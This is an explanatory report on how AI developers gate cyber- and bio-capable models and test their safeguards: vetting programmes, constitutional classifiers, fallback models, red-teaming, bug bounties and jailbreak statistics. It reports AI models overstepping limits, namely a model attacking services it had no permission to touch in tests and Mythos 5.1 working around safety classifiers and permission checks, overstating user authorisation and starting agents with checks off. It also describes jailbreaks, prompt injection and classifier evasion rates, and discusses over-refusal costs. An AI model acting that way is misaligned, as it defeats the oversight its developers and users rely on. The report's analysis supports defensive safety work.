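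OpenAI followed the same pattern on November 5 with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. It started with selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to reach the rest of that tier over the following weeks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) reports that API requests must come from approved networks by default. Someone who stole a password could therefore not use it from another network unless the customer had turned this setting off. OpenAI rated both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity, but it sold Astra to the public and limited GPT-6 Cyber to vetted users. The rating did not determine who got access, since the two models differed in how much of that capability they would make available to users.

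A programme that lifts safeguards for trusted people needs to test the model as well as vet its users. Vetting does not stop the model itself from going beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's models did in July when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-6 Cyber by giving it a hard task surrounded by easily hacked services that it had no permission to touch. According to Riley, the model attacked one of them in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, and in no runs after OpenAI added safety instructions.

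Google took a more restrictive approach with Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model. On September 30 it said it would keep the model from the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Vetted defenders get it without cybersecurity guardrails through the Fairwind Program, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). This is closer to Anthropic's position in April than to its position in June. People who wanted Argon for ordinary work had to wait, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had by then found ways to sell the public filtered versions of their models. Google's choice prevents more legitimate uses, but it does not depend on filters that attackers may learn to defeat.

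### How much time restriction buys

The main argument for all these programmes is that they let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. In August Anthropic wrote that Glasswing had given defenders this head start. That is true only if the restricted model was ahead of what everyone else could use and defenders repaired flaws in the meantime.

Epoch AI, a research institute, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, but it found the practical gain in discovering them unclear. Anthropic forecast the same month that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

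A rival had already caught up on one important set of tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through 95 hacking exercises. On the hardest group, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that GPT-5.5 was already available in ChatGPT and through the API, while Anthropic was still limiting Mythos to a small group.

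Both findings can be right, because Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview with the trend, and OpenAI could rise above the same trend soon afterwards. But defenders have only until the nearest rival catches up, which on AISI's tests took far less than seven months. Those tests are limited, since the simulated network had no defenders watching it, and equal scores on set exercises don't prove that two models are equally good at finding unknown flaws in real software.

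Members of the public were also subject to OpenAI's safeguards, which gave defenders some protection after GPT-5.5 came out, though perhaps not much. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version was effective.

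The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have restricted Mythos because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic rationed Fable 5 among its subscribers in June because of limited capacity. But a capacity shortage would not show that the safety reason was false. Anthropic could have had both problems, and in April it could not have been sure how soon a rival would match its model.

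The evidence on repairs casts more doubt on the argument. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. Reviewers rated more than 33,000 of the total as critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because the figure comes from surveying only some partners.

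These are counts of flaws found. Someone must still confirm each flaw, report it to the software's maintainers, write a fix and get users to install it. Anthropic acknowledged in June that this work had become the bottleneck. On October 8, six months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A large backlog of known but unfixed flaws is itself dangerous if it leaks.

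Defenders may need a new head start with each generation of models. The Linux Foundation was among the first Glasswing partners in April. Shao reports that in November OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These exploits need an attacker who already has ordinary access to the machine, which limits the damage. But the stronger model still found hundreds of flaws that seven months of work with earlier models had not removed, even though Linux is heavily examined.

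Restricting access probably gave defenders weeks to a few months before a comparable model reached the public, and longer before one without safeguards did. That time is useful in emergencies. A developer that justifies restricted access this way should report how many serious flaws had fixes installed before wider release, because the number of flaws found does not measure what the delay achieved.

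### Who is left out

O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that vetting protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies depend on receive large numbers of flaw reports. The objection has some force, because some of the world's richest companies dominated the first Glasswing list. Trusted access also lets firms such as IBM and Cisco build OpenAI's models into what they sell, so a small organisation may end up buying protection from a larger one that got the model first.

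The companies have responded mostly with money. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It added $35 million in credits for open-source work in August and free scans in October. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Credits make the model affordable, but they don't give volunteers more time to review its findings. Free scans could make the backlog worse unless they come with tested repairs and people to help install them.

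Individual maintainers and researchers can now join Anthropic's Defense tier, so the exclusion is narrower than it was in April. They still can't join the Red Team tier, even if exploit development is their main work. OpenAI accepts approved individuals in both Daybreak tiers, although it started GPT-6 Cyber with a selected group of customers. Anthropic's rule is easier to enforce, since an organisation can supervise its staff and control their devices. But it treats employment as a sign of trustworthiness, which is a poor fit for a field where people working alone have long found important flaws.

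The June expansion of Glasswing reached more than 15 countries, and NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access too (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). But foreign defenders face a different obstacle, because the US government takes part in reviewing every application for the highest tier. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capability or that a government could compel access, according to the October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program*. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

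A government that can order a company to hand over its login can use an account meant for defense to launch attacks. But an honest power company in such a country can't do anything to improve its application. Although it benefits when others repair shared software such as Linux, nobody else will repair the systems it built itself. Giving such applicants scan results without direct access to the model would be better than refusing them outright, though a government that obtained the results could misuse them too.

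Unapproved people can gain use of an approved account, and the risk grows as a programme admits more people. In its Defense tier, Anthropic requires API keys (the codes that let software use an account) to expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026, it will not allow them at all. The higher tiers already do without them. OpenAI uses hardware keys and approved networks for the same purpose. These measures work better against theft than against sharing, since an employee can still pass on an answer or run a request for a friend. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval covers every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work.

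Monitoring is the usual fallback safeguard, but some customers are exempt from data retention and can use the programme internally with no records kept. They may have good reasons, such as protecting details of flaws in their own systems. Anthropic is preparing an arrangement that would let eligible organisations store the records in cloud systems they control. Until a customer has this arrangement, neither Anthropic nor an auditor can use stored requests to reconstruct what the customer's staff did with the model.

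### What a vetting process has to record

An auditor should be able to pick any account and any past date and find out who could use the model and why. The developer needs to keep the identity evidence it checked, or at least a record of what kind it was, who checked it and when. It also needs to record the tier the applicant asked for, the tier it got and the written criterion behind the decision. If a government took part, the file should show whether it gave advice or whether it approved or blocked the applicant, so that an auditor can later tell whose judgement was wrong.

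The file also has to record the exact model version, the filters lifted, any special training to reduce refusals, and the permitted uses, users and networks. It should separate the security controls the developer verified from those the customer only attested to. An exemption from data retention needs its own entry, with a reason and an end date, because it removes evidence that an auditor would otherwise use. Permission to serve outside customers also needs its own entry, because it extends the benefits of access to people the developer hasn't vetted.

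An approval can go out of date when staff leave, a company changes owners or a testing firm loses its accreditation, so the record should include the date of the next check and every warning, restriction or withdrawal. If an account is misused, the auditor can then see whether the applicant deceived the developer at the start or the developer missed a later change.

Refusals matter as much as approvals for judging whether the process is fair. Without naming anyone, a developer could publish how many applicants it approves and refuses, and how long they wait, by country, type of applicant and size of organisation. Small foreign firms may lack the required evidence more often than other applicants, so a high refusal rate among them would not prove bias. An auditor could test for bias by comparing applications that had similar evidence but different outcomes.

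Decisions to widen access also need a record, written before the change, of the evidence that justified it, which safeguards had improved and how much misuse would lead to its reversal. For Fable 5, such a record would have shown what changed between June 2 and June 9.

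## Blocking dangerous requests during use

Trusted access programmes cover a small number of vetted users. Everyone else's requests to a powerful model pass through filters, which must classify each request with little information about who sent it.

### One request through a guarded model

Anthropic trains its models, including Fable 5, to decline requests such as for help with growing a dangerous virus, but the training does not work consistently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the versions it released in September, reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The model did better with the safety instructions it receives before each conversation on Claude.ai.

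Classifiers add a defence that does not depend on the model itself refusing a request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two of them. The first checks the request and can block it before the model answers. The second scores the answer as the model writes it, updating the score after every token (a word or part of a word), and stops the answer if the score passes a set threshold. The software around the classifiers also has to work correctly. In one test, an error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

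Sharma and colleagues estimated what each layer adds by replaying a sample of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version with no safety training gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time, and training it to refuse lowered this only to 14%. An input classifier brought the rate down to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The starting rate is low, probably because many attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that they were asking for something else. The attackers had also written these prompts to get past safeguards, so trained refusal probably works better against people who ask directly.

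When a classifier flagged a request, Fable 5 originally fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. This is a safeguard because Opus 4.8 is a weaker model that can do less damage, and it is itself trained to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic can also run Fable 5 in a mode that blocks the answer instead, and it used this mode to test the cybersecurity classifiers.

Besides cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the new classifiers look for distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model) and work that would speed up the development of frontier AI. At launch, the safeguard against this last kind of work made Fable 5's answers less effective without switching models or telling the user, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Two days after the launch, it changed the safeguard to an ordinary fallback, according to the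 changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. This was a clear improvement, because a user who isn't told about the safeguard can't distinguish it from a weak model, and so can't report a false positive.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the model may help with. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes three categories of use in the constitution for Claude Opus 4: prohibited, possibly acceptable but relevant to the threat, and clearly acceptable. For chemical weapons, the rules might allow the model to explain high-school chemistry but prohibit it from helping to purify restricted chemicals.

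A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category in the rules. The developers translate and reword these examples to produce more, and have another model generate new attacks. They add many harmless conversations and train a smaller model to tell the harmful examples from the rest. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and produce new examples without waiting for real misuse.

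The output classifier has the harder task because it judges an answer before it is finished. At each token, it uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Developers also have to choose a threshold, the score at which the classifier intervenes. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within several limits, one of which was that refusals in a set of ordinary conversations could rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points. A stricter limit on these refusals would have let more jailbreaks through.

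The best-known results for the first version describe two different systems. The first was a prototype, which about 183 active testers attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. No attack they reported got it to answer all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for commercial use. The second system covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Human testers had not specifically attacked this system, and the rise in refusals amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested. With the prototype's wider rules, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

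Anthropic has since reported that a bug bounty on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues argue that even an imperfect filter can protect against a long project. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at all ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent. That fits an attacker who has to find a new trick for each question, but not one with a universal jailbreak, who would succeed at nearly every step.

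### Cheaper and more precise successors

The first classifiers judged the request and the answer separately, and some attacks made each look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Testers found less than half as many serious jailbreaks per attempt, but the new classifier needed 50% more computation.

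To save computing power, the researchers added a lightweight classifier that screens everything and passes whatever looks suspicious to the more compute-intensive one. The first classifier can produce many false positives, since each one uses some computing power but does not by itself block the user. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks whether the topic is biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.

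In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of it to the second stage. For those exchanges, the final score was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

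| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large, and Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is less certain because the last row rests on a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, testers would have found about four, so luck could explain part of the difference. Expert testers working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, though this took substantial effort.

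Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design, the drop is about a third. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists can face a disproportionate share of the refusals even when the average rate is low.

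### The safety margin in Fable 5

Those classifiers looked for a narrow set of weapons questions. Fable 5's classifiers have to cover a much wider range of requests, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block many that it knows are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says it is much larger than in any of Anthropic's previous launches.

A classifier can overestimate or underestimate how dangerous a request is. If it intervened only when a request looked clearly dangerous, it would miss every dangerous request that it rated slightly too low. Anthropic therefore makes it intervene at a lower level of apparent danger. The cybersecurity classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and at launch they also blocked ambiguous ones, such as a request to search for vulnerabilities. They block some requests that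 are very likely harmless as well.

The margin also limits what a jailbreak achieves. A minor jailbreak may get the model to answer a request in the margin that the classifier should have blocked, while dangerous requests stay blocked. At the end of June, Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. Anthropic has an interest in classing them this way, but the distinction is useful because a jailbreak that gets a model to do routine debugging matters much less than one that gets it to attack a power grid.

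Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions at launch. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, that figure includes correct fallbacks, so it is an upper limit on disruption and not the false positive rate. It can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which counts individual queries and covers a much narrower range of topics. The average also doesn't show which users are affected. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a biologist might see one in almost every session.

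thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the trade-off on the grounds that the practical alternative to falling back 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. This seems right for most customers. It was little comfort to biologists, since Opus all the time was close to what they got.

### Why a flag is weak evidence against a user

Dangerous requests are probably rare, which limits what a developer can conclude from a flag. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99 of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones.

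| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 39,996 | 959,904 | 999,900 |
| Total | 40,095 | 959,905 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier misses just one harmful session, but only about 1 in 400 of its flags is correct. If the developer banned the user after every flag, it would ban users over about 400 harmless sessions for each harmful one. Checking each flag for five minutes would take staff more than 3,300 hours. With fallback, a harmless user who is wrongly flagged gets one weaker answer, and the developer doesn't have to decide whether the user is dangerous.

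Reducing false positives would improve the ratio of real to false flags much more than catching the last harmful session, which would barely change it. If the classifier flagged 0.05% of harmless sessions, it would produce about 500 false flags, and roughly one flag in six would be real. Banning users after a single flag would still ban about five harmless users for each attacker.

The result also depends on the figure of 100 harmful sessions, which is the hardest number for a developer to know because it sees only the misuse it detects. With 10,000 harmful sessions, caught at the same rate, about one flag in five would point to a harmful session. A virologist will trigger the filter repeatedly for innocent reasons, so several flags on one account may not be much stronger evidence than one. A decision to ban someone therefore needs evidence about what the person is trying to do, which has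 to come from monitoring after release.

### The costs of falling back

Falling back to another model when a request is flagged is gentler than a ban, but it still makes the product worse. In July, many users thought Fable 5 had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmark test showed that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had acknowledged that a classifier added in June would flag more harmless coding and debugging.

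The September models allow a direct comparison because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its cybersecurity safeguards intervened, although paddo notes that the test has no cybersecurity tasks and covers subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Anthropic used an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards for this test, so the gap may be smaller for customers.

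A weaker model can also be easier to attack. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that an AI agent working for somebody else will follow them. Paddo reports that in one test of these attacks, the safeguards sent 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to a weaker model. Every successful attack came from the weaker model's answers, and none came from the 2,826 answers Fable 5.1 produced.

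This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that succeeded, because the classifiers sent the most suspicious requests to the weaker model. But Anthropic also found that the fallback models answer some harmful requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. The choice of fallback model is therefore a release condition too. The fallback model should be weak in the dangerous subject but still good at refusing harmful requests and resisting hidden instructions. A developer that tests only its main model won't know whether the fallback model meets these requirements.

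### Biologists and security workers

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew Fable 5's broad biology filter would frustrate legitimate users. The company's assessments showed that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

Anthropic narrowed the filter on August 7. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked inside and outside experts for comments, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now use Fable 5 to interpret lab results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and health professionals could use it for more clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to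 a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The size of the drop suggests that most of the blocked questions had been everyday ones, but it doesn't show how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic wrote that it had checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no rate. The definition of the 85% figure also shifted slightly, from all biology-related fallbacks in August to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Someone checking the claim should ask for the rate for each group, and for the number of dangerous test requests that got through before and after the change.

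In September, Anthropic expected Fable 5.1 to bring about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the improvement came from a rule change that let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. A developer can reduce false positives by making its classifier more accurate or by permitting more, and a single percentage doesn't separate the two effects. Anthropic still sent penetration testing (authorised attacks on a customer's systems), exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs to its Opus models. It also kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and the model's safeguards remained more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

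There is little public evidence on how well this works for defenders. Paddo cites two anonymous comments, which are too few to show how common the problems they describe are. One commenter in Anthropic's verification programme found Fable still unusable for writing rules that detect intrusions. Another complained that the programme lifts safeguards for a whole organisation and not for individual users.

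Anthropic mainly relies on vetting to give access to professionals whose work the safeguards would block. By September it had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists, but access to Mythos 5.1 was at first limited to US organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity as recently expanded. Fable 5.2 keeps strong safeguards in both fields, so researchers without Anthropic's approval still can't rely on the public model for this work.

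### What a filter cannot see

A more accurate classifier would not solve the problem of dual-use requests because, as with requests for exploit code, the wording may not show whether a request comes from a drug company or someone planning an attack. Legitimate medical research can involve dangerous materials. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

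A harmful project can also consist of requests that are each harmless on their own. The exchange classifier helps when the requests are in one conversation, because it can compare the answer with everything that led to it. It can't connect requests spread over several accounts, or work that an attacker does with another company's model. Paddo reports that the testing firm Trajectory Labs got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in 74 hours and 6,500 requests, but got four with the help of a second, weaker model. Finding patterns across many requests is a task for monitoring.

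Getting past a filter may also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who needs reliable instructions may gain little from a model this inaccurate. But the gap between the two results suggests that other jailbreaks could reduce accuracy less, as the researchers warn.

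Long agent tasks are even harder to filter, because an agent may take hundreds of steps, reading files and running commands, and a step that looks routine may be part of an attack. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers only on a chatbot with preset questions. False positives also do more harm in agent tasks, because a single one can change the model in the middle of a job. In one outside test of prompt injection, about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's evaluation of computer use, any task on which the safeguards intervened scored zero.

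The agent may also get around the filter without an attacker asking it to. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These behaviours appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and in each case the model was trying to finish the user's task.

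## Testing the safeguards before release

Developers do not expect their filters to stop every attack, so before release they need to estimate how much work it takes to get past the filters and how much dangerous help an attacker would then get. Most of the evidence comes from red-teaming.

### Setting up a test

Testing safeguards requires a written claim that the test could prove wrong, such as "A novice would need weeks of effort to get detailed answers to most of these weapons questions." This claim specifies an attacker, a harm and an amount of work, whereas "The safeguards are robust" is too vague to test.

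*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could test such a claim. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The developer then plots requests answered against hours spent for each tester. This is more informative than a pass or a fail because a tester who gets fifty answers in a day has found a much larger weakness than one who gets a single answer.

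The testers should be more skilled than the attackers named in the claim and have at least the same resources. Clymer and colleagues propose paying testers well for breaking in and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company. Testers who keep losing accounts to bans spend less time looking for weaknesses, so the developer can leave their accounts open, tell them when it would have banned them, and add the time it takes to get a new account, as measured by a second team.

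The developer should test the configuration it will release, with the same classifiers and thresholds. When testers find a weakness, the developer should fix it and test again, preferably with attacks it did not use to develop the fix. A filter trained on one attack may block that attack but miss a variation of it.

Developers also have to decide which successful jailbreaks matter. Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks after it restored access to Fable 5. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The first score depends on what other tools are available. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, if no other tool could find it,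 but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it. A test that counts only universal jailbreaks would miss a narrow one that exposes a critical flaw in widely used software, but Anthropic can raise the rating of such a jailbreak.

### What Anthropic tested for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4, meant to stop long series of weapons questions. Anthropic thought it could not yet confidently quantify the risk of a catastrophe, so it set itself a qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them.

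The largest test with people was a public challenge to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. On the first question, 339 people got past the filters, but only four people answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and they took 50 hours on average. Even people who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours for the last one, so their methods did not carry over easily between questions. A grader also told participants how good their answers were, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Real attackers get no such help, so they would probably need longer, or would not know whether an answer was correct.

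But Anthropic did not ship the classifiers that the red-teamers attacked. The production classifiers were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, and either change could make them easier to defeat. Anthropic used automated tests to compare the two. On a collection of attacks that had worked before, the release candidate blocked 98.3%, while the prototype that had withstood about 3,000 hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1%. The release candidate also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. These results are good evidence that the release candidate was at least as strong as the prototype against known attacks, but weaker evidence about attacks that nobody had tried yet.

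Anthropic tested its repairs more convincingly, using attacks written after the ones it trained on. It split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date and trained a classifier on variations of the older half. The success rate of the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%, though the same group of testers had written both halves. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but it could take days more to reach users. The new classifier also blocked more harmless material, with false positives on one set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

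#### Does a successful jailbreak give useful help?

Anthropic also compared the answers people got through jailbreaks with those of an unguarded model by counting the important details in each. On the sixth question, the jailbreak answers averaged 6.0 points and the unguarded model's averaged 9.6. On the second, the jailbreak answers scored slightly higher, at 4.8 against 4.4. Anthropic points out that the testers moved on as soon as an answer passed, so part of the gap on the other questions may be because they stopped early.

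In a small trial that measured usefulness more directly, Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group of eight had only internet search, another also had a model without safeguards, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the others. The jailbreak group did about as well as the group with only internet search, despite having an extra day because of technical problems.

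This suggests that the jailbreak badly damaged the model's answers. But with eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns against applying the result to other jailbreaks.

#### Anthropic's estimate of the remaining risk

Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on about 10 to 20% of days, or fewer. This estimate depends as much on how quickly jailbreaks are repaired as on how difficult they are to find. To stay within 20%, new jailbreaks of this kind could appear at most once every 50 days if each repair took ten days, or once every five days if each repair took one day.

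Even at that rate, someone working on a weapon for two months might have a working jailbreak on 6 to 12 days. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might get a complete plan quickly and then carry it out without the model, but provisionally left this case out of its main analysis. The estimate is least reassuring about attackers who can save up their questions and wait for a day when a jailbreak works.

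### Fable 5 and the meaning of 1,000 hours

Anthropic ran an outside bug bounty on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers before release. In over 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak. Other outside organisations also failed to find one that worked on long agent tasks, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial testing period.

Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours puts a rough upper limit on the rate at which testers find them. If they find them at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1,000λ). This chance is 5% when λ is about 0.003, and lower at higher rates. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 3 jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, or one every 330 hours or so.

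If people spent 10,000 hours attacking Fable 5 after its public release, a rate at that upper limit would still produce about 30 universal jailbreaks. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. Lowering the limit to 1 per 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak.

The calculation also applies only to attackers like the testers. AISI's progress suggests that its specialists, with their methods and access, find weaknesses faster than the average bounty hunter, so the bounty's limit shouldn't be applied to them. It also doesn't apply to a criminal group that works for months or has a better automated attack.

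A test's results also depend on how the hours are divided among testers. In Anthropic's earlier challenge, nobody answered all eight questions in less than about 33 hours. If Fable 5 were equally hard to jailbreak, 1,000 hours of testing would find nothing if 100 people worked 10 hours each, but might find several jailbreaks if 10 people worked 100 hours each. A developer should publish the hours per tester as well as the total, along with the testers' experience and what they could see.

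Pay affects how hard testers try to break a model's safeguards. Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of the safeguards on Opus 4, and calculated that the top prize came to $520 an hour for someone who needed 50 hours. But most testers fail and earn nothing. Someone with a working jailbreak might also sell it for more elsewhere, so Anthropic planned to watch black-market prices.

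Anthropic's other tests of Fable 5 were narrower. One outside partner sent it single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. This rules out the easiest attacks, but a determined attacker would send more than one message and try techniques that aren't public. In its system card for the model, Anthropic concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The bounty supports this conclusion for ordinary testers, but AISI's partial attack is a reason to doubt it for the best ones. An outsider would want to know how long AISI had and how many kinds of request the attack covered. SecurityWeek reported that a researcher claimed a jailbreak after launch, though Anthropic found no meaningful uplift in the examples.

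### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: repairing and testing again

According to OpenAI's system card, the universal jailbreak that AISI developed for GPT-5.5 in six hours also worked in agent tasks, where the model acts over many turns. AISI could not verify the final fix because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem.

OpenAI also had evidence from separate campaigns in which outside red-teamers attacked the cybersecurity safeguards. The final version blocked every serious jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from those campaigns, but that doesn't show whether it would block AISI's attack. Rerunning that attack on a correctly configured version would probably have been quick, because the attack already existed. A developer could withhold release until the people who found an attack have retried it and the safeguards have blocked it.

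OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes testing by four private red-teaming organisations, which got access on June 3, more than a month before OpenAI published the card on July 9. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each request. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch.

OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching for universal jailbreaks automatically. To see whether an attack left the model useful, it tested the jailbroken model on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best attack, nearly the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With an early version of the safeguards switched on, it solved 10.0% under that attack, and after further repairs it solved none.

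The first pair of figures is worrying because this jailbreak hardly damaged the model's abilities. The fall to zero is good news about one known attack, but OpenAI had used that attack to guide its repairs, so the result can't show how well the safeguards resist a new one.

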